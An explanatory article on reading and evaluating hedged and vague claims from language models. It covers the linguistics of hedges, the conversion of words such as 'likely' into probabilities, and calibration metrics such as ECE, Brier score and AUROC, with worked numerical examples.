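# How to read and evaluate hedged and vague claims from language models

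## Hedges, vague words and calibration

Language models, which are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose, qualify much of what they write. A model may write that something is "probably" the case, that "most" patients respond to a treatment, or that a battle took place "around" a certain year. Hedges, such as "probably" and "I think", lower the speaker's commitment to a claim. Vague terms, such as "most", "safe" and "tall", have no sharp boundary, so it is unclear whether they apply in some cases. Linguists and philosophers studied both kinds of word long before language models existed, and people who test models now borrow many of their distinctions.

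The wording matters because people act on it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) notes that models often state false claims decisively. A figure such as "25% confident" sounds awkward in conversation, so many researchers want models to express doubt in words, as people do. To check whether those words are informative, a reader first has to break the hedged sentence into its parts.

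### The parts of a qualified statement

Suppose a user asks about a medicine and the model answers, "The drug is probably safe for most adults, though I'm not certain about the dose." The main claim is that the drug is safe for most adults, and "probably" is a hedge on it. If the model dropped "probably", it would be making the same claim more confidently. Dropping "most" would change the claim itself, from one about a majority of adults to one about adults in general.

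The claim that a drug is safe for most adults, with a caveat that the dose is uncertain, contains two vague words, "most" and "safe". "Most" could mean 51% of adults, though a reader may well expect it to mean a good deal more. Whether the drug is safe depends on who takes it (a healthy thirty-year-old or a seventy-year-old with kidney disease), how much they take, and whether the alternative is another drug or an untreated illness. The caveat mentions only the dose, but safety depends on the dose, so the caveat also weakens the claim that the drug is safe.

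| Part | Words in the example | What a checker would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | the drug is safe for most adults | How many adults the drug harms, and how badly |
| Hedge | probably | How often claims with this hedge turn out true |
| Vague terms | safe, most | How much harm "safe" allows, and how large a share "most" requires |
| Context | (left unstated) | Which adults, at what dose, compared with what |
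| Caveat | though I'm not certain about the dose | Whether the doubt concerns the usual dose, the maximum, or the whole claim |

One adult's severe reaction does not refute the answer "This drug is probably safe for most adults," because "most" allows exceptions. A trial in which the drug badly harmed six adults in ten would refute it. The claim would be false even with "probably," which only marks less than full commitment to it.

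### Shields and approximators

The linguistic use of "hedge" goes back to the early 1970s, when the linguist George Lakoff, in *Hedges* (1973), applied it to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was interested in category membership, which he treated as a matter of degree. As a rough guess at his own intuitions about American men, he rated a 5'7" man as tall to degree 0.3, a 5'11" man as tall to degree 0.8, and a man above 6'3" as simply tall. Adding a hedge changes how well the word fits at each height. "Sort of tall" fits men in the middle of the scale best and does not fit those at the top, who are really tall. Similarly, "sort of a bird" is false of a robin, because a robin is clearly a bird. It is true or nearly true of a chicken, and false of a cow.

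All of these hedges change what the speaker claims. Lakoff also mentioned a quite different kind of sentence, "I suppose that Harry is coming", and credited the observation to Robin Lakoff. Here the speaker is making a weakened assertion that Harry is coming, rather than saying that he is coming to some degree.

Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) gave the two kinds separate names in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, a study of talk among physicians in a large paediatric intensive-care unit, where much of the technical medicine was uncertain. According to Viadrina's *Hedging*, a survey of the linguistic literature, they called a hedge an approximator if it affects the conditions under which the sentence is true, as in "His feet were sort of blue". A shield doesn't change those conditions but shows how committed the speaker is to the whole proposition, as in "I think his feet were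 blue". If the feet were bluish grey, the first sentence is true and the second is at best doubtful.

The difference affects how to mark a model's answer. If the correct dose of a medicine is 210 mg, a model that writes "roughly 200 mg" has made a correct statement, in the ordinary sense of "roughly", while one that writes "I believe it is exactly 200 mg" has made a false statement with reduced commitment. A marker who treats both answers as "hedged and nearly right" overlooks that only the first is correct.

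*Hedged testimony*, by the philosopher Peter van Elswyk, argues that a speaker who makes a plain statement signals knowledge of its content, and that a shield weakens the statement by suspending that signal. The hedge also changes which replies make sense. "How do you know that?" is a fair challenge to "The drug is safe" but an odd one to "Probably, the drug is safe", where it is better to ask why the speaker finds it probable. Hedges also differ in strength. Whatever is probable is possible, but not the reverse, so "it is possible that" commits a speaker to less than "probably" does, though this doesn't establish a numerical probability for either phrase.

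Skelton, whom the Viadrina survey quotes with approval, objected that the two-way split holds only in the abstract and describes sentences on a page better than language in use. Real prose mixes the two kinds. A law paper that the University of Oxford's *Textual Example* analyses for students contains the approximator "somewhat less convincing" within a few lines of "it might be that", which limits the writer's commitment. Some phrases are also hard to classify. One writer in the survey groups "to a certain extent" with "perhaps" and "might" as a sign of incomplete commitment to a proposition, though the phrase can just as easily be read as limiting the content.

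Whether a phrase is a hedge depends on context. "I think the drug is safe" is a weakened answer to "Is the drug safe?", but it is a full-strength report of an opinion when the question is "Do you think the drug is safe?" As van Elswyk points out, the second question makes the speaker's view the topic. A program that counts every "I think" as doubt will therefore misread some answers. Skelton's objection is a good reason to read hedges in context, but readers still need to distinguish a claim's content from the speaker's commitment to it, because checking each takes different evidence.

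### Politeness and routine disclaimers

People also hedge when they are sure. A reviewer who has found an error may write "this might perhaps be a mistake" to spare the author. Brown and Levinson, in the best-known account, treat such hedges as ways of saving face, either the hearer's or the speaker's own. Hübler, another linguist in the Viadrina survey, thought people hedge to lower the risk of being contradicted, since a speaker who turns out to be wrong can reply that the claim was only tentative. Habits also differ between groups, so more hedging doesn't necessarily mean less knowledge. In one comparison of students' argumentative essays, Finns hedged more than Americans, and Finnish men more than Finnish women.

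Hedging of this kind need not be a lie, since someone who knows something also thinks it and can truthfully say "I think". But the hearer is worse off, because on van Elswyk's account they have grounds only for a belief as strong as the speaker signalled, when they could have had grounds for a stronger one. The same essay argues that the basic function of hedges must be to alert the hearer to a risk, and that their use for politeness depends on this function. If hedges only protected speakers, hearers would gain nothing from attending to them, and the practice would die out.

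A disclaimer may carry even less information. "Don't hold me to this, but the drug is safe" lowers the speaker's responsibility but still signals that the speaker knows the drug is safe, so van Elswyk does not count such prefaces as hedges. The nearest equivalents in a model's output are stock lines such as "I am only an AI" or "please consult a doctor". If a model adds "please consult a doctor" to every medical answer, a reader cannot use it to tell unreliable answers from reliable ones, even if the advice is sound and the developer has good legal reasons for including it. A phrase carries information about probability only if it appears more often when the model is more likely to be wrong. A reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether "probably" in the drug answer meets that condition or is a habit of tone.

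### Uncertainty and vagueness

A sincere "probably safe" can have two different reasons behind it. The model may lack facts, such as how often the drug damages the liver, and a trial report would settle the matter. Or all the facts may be available, and the only open question is whether "safe" is the right word for a drug that gives one adult in twelve a mild headache and does nothing worse. This is a borderline case, in which competent speakers who know all the facts may still disagree about whether the term applies, and another trial would not resolve their disagreement.

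Lakoff gives the example of a member of the New Left who calls President Nixon a murderer and a Republican spokesman who denies it. The two may agree completely about what Nixon did but disagree about which criteria should determine who counts as a murderer.

*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) describes the sorites paradox, an old puzzle that arises from borderline cases. A person 2.5 metres in height is tall, and anyone a millimetre shorter than a tall person seems to be tall too. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a person ten millimetres in height is tall. Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. On the fuzzy-set view, which Lakoff adopted, "tall" applies to a lesser degree as height decreases. Supervaluationists count a statement as true outright only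 if it is true on every way of drawing the line between tall and not tall. On the epistemic theory, "tall" has an exact boundary, but nobody knows where it is.

If the epistemic theory is right, vagueness is a kind of ignorance, and its difference from uncertainty seems less clear. Kenneweg and colleagues build on that theory and model the unknown boundary with probabilities. The distinction still holds for practical purposes, because the ignorance is about the word "safe", not about the drug. Readers can still ask whether more facts about the drug would settle the dispute.

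Many disputes that look borderline disappear once the context is clear. A person can say "I just celebrated my birthday" days later, but can say "I just brushed my teeth" only within minutes. For each of six events, Kenneweg and colleagues fit a time scale to 100 ratings from English speakers. The spread was 935 minutes (about sixteen hours) for brushing one's teeth and more than four years for a marriage. Similarly, adjectives such as "tall" and "young" need a comparison class, the group against which a speaker measures the case. A child who is no longer young for a baby is still young for a person.

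"Safe" can be ambiguous as well as vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes vagueness, where one meaning has an unclear edge, from ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings. Its example "harmful" has both problems. The word may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and each of these has an unclear edge. Likewise, a safe drug may be one that isn't poisonous or one that isn't addictive. The paper's concern is that models pick one reading of such a word and answer as if no other existed. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depict "sex acts" and asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue, which required deciding what the phrase covers. The paper's argument is conceptual and rests on cases like this one. It doesn't measure how often models do this, but it does show that an answer without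 any hedge can still contain an unsettled question.

### Factual and faithful calibration

Calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and some standard, usually the truth. Suppose a model calls a hundred of its claims "70% likely". If about seventy are true, the model is well calibrated at that level. It is overconfident if only fifty are true and underconfident if ninety are. A single claim can't show whether a model is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated model will be wrong about three in ten of the claims it calls 70% likely. The test also works for a word such as "probably", once someone has decided what share of the claims hedged with it should be true.

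This is factual calibration. Faithful calibration means that the wording matches the model's own confidence. Outsiders can't look that confidence up, so researchers estimate it from how consistent the model's answers are. Liu and Cohan ask a model the same question several more times and take the share of new answers that do not contradict the original sentence. If two of ten new answers contradict it, the estimate is 0.8. This quantity is called intrinsic confidence.

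Whether an answer faithfully expresses a model's confidence is a separate question from whether it is true. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time anyone asks, and never hedges. Its intrinsic confidence is as high as the method can measure, and its plain assertion is faithful to that confidence, but the assertion is false because the capital is Canberra. Suppose a second model names Sydney in six samples out of ten and Canberra in four, and a user sees only one answer, "The capital is Canberra." That answer is true, but its wording hides how unstable the model's answers are. A third model might name Canberra every time and always add "I think, but I could be mistaken." Its answer is also true, but the hedge understates the model's confidence.

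Someone deciding whether to take a medicine wants factual calibration, but a model's hedge can at best match the model's confidence. If that confidence is misplaced, better hedging alone will not correct it. What counts as faithful wording is also open to some dispute. Most earlier studies interpret hedges as people would, but Liu and Cohan point out that a model might consistently use "perhaps" where its confidence is high. A reader who had learned that pattern could still make use of the word.

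Vague terms cause problems mainly for the factual standard. To count how many "probably safe" claims are true, someone must decide which of the drugs are safe, and for borderline drugs, that means choosing a threshold. The faithful standard doesn't require this decision. But if a model's own threshold for "safe" shifts between samples, the model will look unsure of the facts about a drug even when those facts are the same in every sample.

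## Converting words such as "likely" into probabilities

To test whether a model uses hedges such as "likely" in a calibrated way, an evaluator must first assign each hedge a probability. This choice can reverse the result. If 70% of a model's "likely" claims are true, the model is slightly underconfident when "likely" means 65%, but overconfident when it means 80%. Researchers have based these probabilities on surveys of people, on the numbers models give when asked what the words mean, and on how often a model was right when it used them. Some institutions also prescribe probabilities for their staff to use.

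### What people take the words to mean

Sherman Kent of the CIA was the first to study systematically what probabilities people attach to words such as "likely". According to *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), he used surveys to assign a probability range to each of the main "words of estimative probability", and the CIA adopted the results. Decades later, Fagen-Ulmschneider surveyed 123 people through social media, and their answers largely agreed with Kent's results.

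*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a much longer list, with 115 expressions from "impossible" at 0.00 to "definite" at 0.99. "Very likely" is 0.853, "likely" 0.655, "possible" 0.464 and "unlikely" 0.198. Duan and colleagues built the list by merging earlier studies that had measured the words in different ways. A 1967 study reported a mean of 0.72 for "likely". A 1982 study reported a range of 0.55 to 0.85, and they used the midpoint. A third study used a seven-point scale, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also drew on a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues (2022), which found a consensus across studies on 35 expressions but also considerable differences between the studies.

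Each expression has 336 ratings on average, but "likely" has 2,227, while nearly half of the expressions have fewer than a hundred and about two dozen have only 27. Some of the ordering is also odd, with "absolutely certain" (0.920) below "certain" (0.962) and "quite probable" (0.600) below "probable" (0.682). These reversals probably arose because different groups of people answered on different scales, so a gap of a few points between two entries means little.

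The list gives one mean for each expression and leaves out how much people disagree. The 1982 range for "likely" was an interquartile range, so half of the respondents gave answers outside a band thirty points wide. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research on people, reports that individuals tend to be consistent in their own usage but differ a good deal from one another. One person may use "likely" for anything with at least a 50% chance, and another only for a chance of 75% or more.

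People disagree most about what probability "possible" conveys. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) takes its human figures from Mosteller and Youtz, who combined 20 studies of 52 expressions. The average for "possible" was about 37%, but respondents split into two groups, one near 0% and the other near 50%.

Context also affects how people read these words. The same review notes that some studies dispute whether even one person reads a word consistently, because the reading depends partly on how common that person thinks the event is. Someone told that snow is "likely" tomorrow may picture a higher chance in January than in May. The severity of the outcome can also matter, so a value from a survey about everyday events may not apply to "likely to cause liver failure".

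Readers of medical leaflets can make large errors when they convert words into probabilities. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of written information about side effects, found that people who read a verbal description of a risk gave higher estimates than people who read a figure. The average difference was about 35 percentage points for side effects in the "common" category and about 10 points for "rare" ones. Even among people who read a figure, at most half gave the correct probability afterwards.

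A few words are safer to convert than the rest. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (Hashim, 2024), a systematic review, found five terms that laypeople and health professionals interpret reliably. An institution can also define the terms itself. A directive for US intelligence agencies, for example, defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%. Readers often ignore such guidelines, so *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting the ranges on 924 people, including printing the range in brackets after the word. An official scale is a fair standard for judging a model instructed to follow it, but a poor guide to what an ordinary reader will understand.

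### Why a distribution is safer than a single number

If half of a model's readers take "possible" to mean 5% and the other half take it to mean 45%, the mean is 25%, a figure no reader has in mind. If the model's "possible" claims come true 25% of the time, converting the word to its mean interpretation makes the model look perfectly calibrated on those claims, even though every reader is off by 20 percentage points.

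The general rule is short. Let μ be the mean reading of a word, σ² the variance of people's readings, and *a* the share of claims with that word that are true. The average squared error across readers is then

(μ − *a*)² + σ².

A dictionary of means captures only the first term, which is zero in the example. The whole error of 0.04 comes from the second term. Better calibration can remove the first term, but reducing the second requires a clearer word or a number beside the word.

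In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) kept the whole distribution of people's answers. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was, in steps of five percentage points. Nobody could know whether the boss had two pets, so the answers reflected little besides the wording. Each person rated each of 14 expressions twice, which gave 188 answers per expression. The score for a new answer, from a person or a model, is the share of those 188 answers that match it. If 30% of the human answers for a word were 70, an answer of 70 scores 0.30. This measure, called proportional agreement, allows for several acceptable readings of a word, though it gives the most common answer the highest score. A smooth curve can also replace the raw answers.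 For example, one method for rewriting hedges uses a lexicon of Beta distributions.

### How models read the words

Belem and colleagues gave the same task to ten models of the time, including GPT-4. Seven of them turned the words into numbers much as people do. But when the models could check a statement against what they had learned, such as "the capital city of Peru is Lima", they gave higher numbers for the same word if the statement was true than if it was false. The truth of the statement should not have mattered, because the question was still how sure the speaker was. This effect was much larger in the models than in people.

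An LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another, may share this bias when it turns hedges into numbers. If so, it would give the same hedge a higher probability in answers it agrees with. Since those answers are also more often right, the model under test would look better calibrated than it is. The evaluator can avoid this by looking hedges up in a fixed table, or by showing the judge each hedge attached to a neutral claim.

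Tang and colleagues found wider gaps between models and people. Their study has since appeared in *npj Complexity*, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, an article for general readers, co-author Kejriwal (2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while the reader assumes about 65%. The example is hypothetical, but the 2024 preprint reports a measured gap of the same size, 15 points, between GPT-4's median for "likely" and the median of the 123 people in the social-media survey.

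The figure is for an old model. The preprint covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4, which was trained mainly on Chinese text. GPT-4's estimates differed significantly from people's on 12 of 17 expressions, though they agreed on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". The prompt's language made a large difference for some phrases. For example, GPT-4's median estimate for "we doubt" differed by 40 percentage points between English and Chinese.

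Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found their ratings closer to people's. They asked each model ten times for a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, with no surrounding sentence. The models' average ratings put the expressions in the same order as people's ratings and matched them almost exactly for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Most other expressions were also rated somewhat higher than in the human surveys. The excess seemed about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues treat that difference as only suggestive.

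The models treated "likely" and "unlikely" more like exact opposites than people did. If the words were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100%. The human averages add up to 85%, and the models' to about 96%.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's conversions were consistent. They gave the model a number, asked for a word that fits it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stands for. The final number differed from the starting number by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four small models, including Llama3-8B at 27.7, had a larger average error than the 25 points that would result from always answering 50, so an evaluator should test a small model before using it for the conversion. Asking for an explanation made most answers more consistent but sometimes caused new mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano once reversed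 the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance.

All these tests measure how a model defines a word on request. When a model writes "likely" in the middle of an answer, the word may not correspond to any probability, or may correspond to a different one from the figure the model gives when asked. Evaluators therefore have to examine the model's own answers to learn how much confidence "likely" warrants there.

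### A dictionary fitted to right and wrong answers

Duan and colleagues converted hedges into probabilities with a method they call VOCAL. They told models to include hedges from a supplied list in their answers, then extracted the hedges from each answer and marked the answer right or wrong. VOCAL gives each hedge a value, and an answer's confidence *c* is the average value of its hedges. The penalty is −ln *c* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer's penalty is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.7 at 0.5. VOCAL finds the values that best predict the marks by making the average penalty as small as possible.

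When a hedge always appears alone, its best value is the share of answers containing it that were right. If seven out of ten were right, the value is 0.7. This works poorly for a hedge that appears only once, which gets 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

To steady such rare hedges, VOCAL adds a smoothing term, an extra penalty when two similar phrases have different values. For each pair of phrases it is

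γ × similarity × (*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ)²,

where γ, set to 0.005, controls the strength. The aim is to let phrases with similar meanings support one another, but the similarity measure compares their form, by counting the three-part sequences they share. If these are runs of three letters, which Duan and colleagues do not specify, "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct runs and count as close relatives. "Likely" and "probable" share none. The smoothing would then pull opposites together and leave synonyms apart.

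Even so, the fitted values predicted right and wrong answers better than the human table did. Duan and colleagues measured discrimination, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 0.41 with the human table and about 0.6 with VOCAL.

### Why "likely" came out at zero

The individual values are much harder to believe. For GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, "I think" has the value 0.710, "very likely" 0.355 and "likely" 0.000. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o uses these phrases very differently from people. Taken literally, the zero suggests that every answer with "likely" was wrong.

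Rare markers explain part of the pattern. VOCAL learned from only 300 questions per dataset, and Duan and colleagues don't report how often any marker appeared. Eight of the 23 entries for GPT-4o are exactly 0.355, including "very likely", "can" and "because", which is not a hedge. They would tie like this if all eight were so rare that the fitting hardly moved them from a common starting point. The values for GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions also seem to reflect a few chance cases. "Likely" has 0.997 and "most likely" 1.000, but "highly likely" has 0.008.

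Rarity is a weaker explanation for the zero for "likely", because Duan and colleagues name the word as a marker that appears often. Rescaling may explain it. Every value in the GPT-4o list is a whole multiple of 1/31 (0.355 is 11/31, for example), and every value in the GPT-3.5 list for the same science questions is a multiple of 1/25. This pattern would appear if someone rounded the original values to two decimals and then stretched each list to run from 0 to 1. If the original GPT-4o values ran from 0.50 to 0.81, "likely" would originally have been 0.50 and "very likely" 0.61. Duan and colleagues describe this kind of stretching for one of their calibration tests but not for these lists, so the explanation remains a guess.

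A hedge's value also depends on the other hedges in the same answers. When a wrong answer contains both "I'm sure" and "likely", VOCAL can reduce the penalty by lowering the value of either phrase.

The values can rank answers, because stretching them does not change their order, but they can't be read as probabilities until an evaluator matches them to actual accuracy. For example, the 35.5% for "very likely" does not mean that GPT-4o is right 35.5% of the time when it writes that phrase. When Duan and colleagues matched the values to accuracy, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for GPT-4o fell from 0.131 to 0.028.

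Anyone who fits such a dictionary should publish the number of answers used to estimate each word's probability. If a model was right in 13 of 20 answers that contained "likely", the estimate is 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 82%.

### Several hedges in one answer

Duan and colleagues also average the values of the hedges in an answer when they use the human table. They follow Budescu and Wallsten (1995), who reported that listeners tend to merge several probability terms in one statement into a middle value. An answer containing both "very likely" and "possible" therefore gets about 0.66.

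Some longer phrases in the human table allow a rough check of the averaging rule. "Not certain" has the value 0.40 and "could be" 0.47, so the average is about 0.44, but people rated the whole phrase "I'm not certain, but it could be" at 0.56, higher than either part. They rated "I'm not sure, but it may be" at 0.53, while the average of "not sure" and "may" is 0.46. The ratings for the parts and the whole phrases seem to come partly from different surveys, so these cases don't refute the rule. They do suggest looking up the whole phrase first and averaging only when the dictionary lacks it.

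Averaging makes sense only when the hedges apply to the same claim. In one of the medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's answer used "fairly confident" for the diagnosis, pernicious anaemia with gastric atrophy, and "most likely" for its cause, autoimmune destruction of cells in the stomach. The human values for these phrases are 0.76 and 0.85, which average 0.81. But the final answer was the autoimmune cause. If "most likely" assumes the diagnosis is correct, the diagnosis and the cause both have to be right, and the confidence is 0.76 × 0.85, or about 0.65. The answer was wrong, and averaging makes the error look more confident than its wording was.

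If two hedges apply to independent claims, the evaluator should score the claims separately. The evaluator should leave approximators such as "roughly" out of the calculation, because they change the content of a claim.

### From a known risk to a word

Sometimes a language model has to convert a probability into words instead. For example, a hospital's forecasting program might calculate a patient's risk and have a language model explain it. Researchers testing this task know which probability the words should convey, so they don't have to guess what the model believes. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models, most of them small, on this task.

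Cerda-Mardini and colleagues simulated 100 forecasts, which differed in their most probable value, from 5% to 95%, and in how tightly the estimates clustered around it. For each forecast, they gave a model 100 sampled estimates and a scenario, such as a flood, a cancer diagnosis or a restaurant recommendation. They asked it to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. They repeated each prompt ten times at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

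Most models were fairly consistent. For likelihood, six of the nine had a consistency score above 0.8, where 1 means the same phrase every time. GPT-5.4 scored 1.00, and Olmo3-7B had the lowest score, 0.45.

The second score, which Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call calibration, measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers. GPT-5.4 reached 0.96 for likelihood, Qwen3-32B 0.78 and DeepSeek's R1-7B only 0.18. The score depends only on order, so a model could do well while calling a 45% risk "very likely", as long as it used even stronger phrases for higher risks. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the models' choices with ranges from expert guidance. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average and most of the others by 0.24 to 0.41. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 by only 0.01.

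Tests of how models read these words would predict the opposite tendency. Petridis and colleagues found that models gave most words higher probabilities than people do. A model that applied those probabilities in its own writing would use a given word only for a higher risk than a person would, so it would tend to understate risks. The two studies used different models and different human standards, so they don't contradict each other outright, but the mismatch is another reason not to infer how a model uses a word from how it defines that word.

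The scores for describing certainty were far lower, and no model exceeded 0.40. Models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". The scores were low partly because the formula reduces a model's score when it leaves phrases unused. A model that used only two of the seven phrases, in perfect order, could score no more than 0.36. The forecasts also covered a narrower range of certainty than the phrases did. For a risk near 50%, their standard deviations ranged from less than two percentage points to about seven, and it isn't clear that "completely uncertain" fit any of them. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the choices against the variance of each forecast, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. Giving the models summary figures instead of raw samples did not improve their choices, which suggests that they have trouble choosing the words.

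### Choosing a dictionary

The choice of dictionary depends on whose understanding the evaluator cares about. For advice to the public, how people similar to the intended readers interpret the words matters most. For ranking one model's answers by reliability, that model's own record is more useful. A dictionary of the average intrinsic confidence behind each marker is for testing faithful calibration. Repeating the analysis with a second dictionary is useful in any case, because if a model is overconfident under one and underconfident under the other, the result depends more on the dictionary than on the model.

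| Dictionary | What its value for "likely" describes | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survey, kept as a distribution | How a group of people read the word | Estimating what readers will believe | Readings shift with context, and many phrases have few ratings |
| Official scale | The range a writer is supposed to mean | Checking a model with instructions to follow that scale | Readers often ignore it |
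| A model's own definitions | The number a model gives when asked | Testing whether an LLM judge can convert hedges | May differ from how the model uses the word in answers |
| Values fitted to right and wrong answers, as in VOCAL | How answers with the word fared, for one model, task and prompt | Ranking that model's answers by reliability | Needs many marked answers, and a further step before the values are probabilities |

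## Testing hedges against how often the model is right

Once each hedge has a probability, an evaluator can test a model's factual calibration. The evaluator asks the model questions with known answers, uses a rule to sort the replies by their wording, and compares each group's accuracy with the probability assigned to its hedge.

### Collecting and sorting the answers

The evaluator asks the model the questions and saves both the replies and the exact prompt. An instruction in the prompt to be concise, or to mention any doubt, can change how many hedges the model writes.

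Coders then label the hedge in each reply. They need a rule for replies with no hedge, which may well be the largest group. "The capital is Canberra" contains no word that a dictionary of hedges would list, but most readers will take it as confident. Leaving such answers out would hide many of a model's most confident errors.

A grader marks each claim against the answer key and ignores the hedge, so "I think it's Sydney" is marked wrong if the correct answer is Canberra. Coders should not see these marks, since someone who knows an answer is wrong may be quicker to notice doubt in it. Replies that name no candidate, such as "I don't know", need their own category because the rules for scoring them differ between benchmarks.

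The evaluator can now group the answers by hedge and work out what share of each group is right. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) uses this share as its definition of a marker's confidence. For a marker W, a set of questions D and a model M,

Conf(W, D, M) = right answers containing W ÷ all answers containing W.

The result holds only for that model and those questions. On a harder set, claims marked "probably" will usually be right less often, even if the model hedges in the same way.

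### Three scores for the same answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with three different hedges, and the evaluator's dictionary assigns them the probabilities in the second column.

| Hedge | Read as | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certainly | 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| probably | 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| possibly | 0.40 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

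Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. If group *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* answers, a confidence of *c*ₖ and an accuracy of *a*ₖ, then

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|.

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.06. A lower value is better. If there are only a few hedges, each can be its own group. When the confidences are spread over the whole scale, evaluators sort them into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and the result depends somewhat on where they set the bin edges.

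In a sample this small, an error of 0.06 is weak evidence of miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model with true accuracies of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40 would still have an average ECE of about 0.05 by chance. The formula takes absolute values, so groups that score above their true accuracy don't cancel out groups that score below it.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each single answer and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An "almost certainly" answer adds (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 if it is right and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is wrong. The three groups add 5.5, 9.2 and 4.8, a total of 19.5 for the hundred answers, so the Brier score is 0.195. Lower is again better, and a model that attached 0.5 to everything would score 0.25.

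AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is expressed with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones, which make 2,176 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the stronger wording in 1,196 pairs, and 664 are ties. The AUROC is (1,196 + 332) ÷ 2,176, or about 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

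Suppose another model also gets 68 answers right but attaches 0.68 to every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, and a user can't tell which third of the answers to check. The first model is clearly more useful, even though its calibration is worse.

The Brier score picks the right model here, since the constant one scores 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.218. The reason is that the score can be split into three parts. With *a* as the overall accuracy,

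Brier = *a*(1 − *a*) + Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*a*ₖ − *a*)².

In the first model's Brier score, 0.005 is the penalty for imperfect calibration, 0.028 is the reduction for hedges that separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones, and 0.218 depends only on how often the model is right. Because of that last part, you can't use Brier scores to compare the hedging of two models with very different accuracy.

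AUROC uses only the order of the hedges. If the evaluator read the three phrases as 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10 instead, ECE and the Brier score would change, but AUROC would stay at 0.70. AUROC is therefore the safest of the three when people agree on which hedges are stronger but not on the numbers they stand for.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured the hedges that models write without being asked to. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B. They used 142 factual questions, each in a complete form, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?", and a form that left out the person or thing in question, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Both forms had the same answer key.

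The models nearly always answered the complete questions, and 39.1% of their answers were wrong. When the questions were incomplete, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time, and 52.0% of the remaining answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Sadi and colleagues report.

| Form of the question | Answer | Number | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | right | 425 | 35 (8.2%) |
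| Complete | wrong | 273 | 61 (22.3%) |
| Incomplete | right | 226 | 37 (16.4%) |
| Incomplete | wrong | 245 | 67 (27.3%) |

Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because 88.9% of the right answers had no hedge either. It is more useful to compare error rates, which were 64.0% for hedged answers and 40.2% for unhedged ones. A hedge was therefore a good reason to check an answer, but the absence of one was little reassurance.

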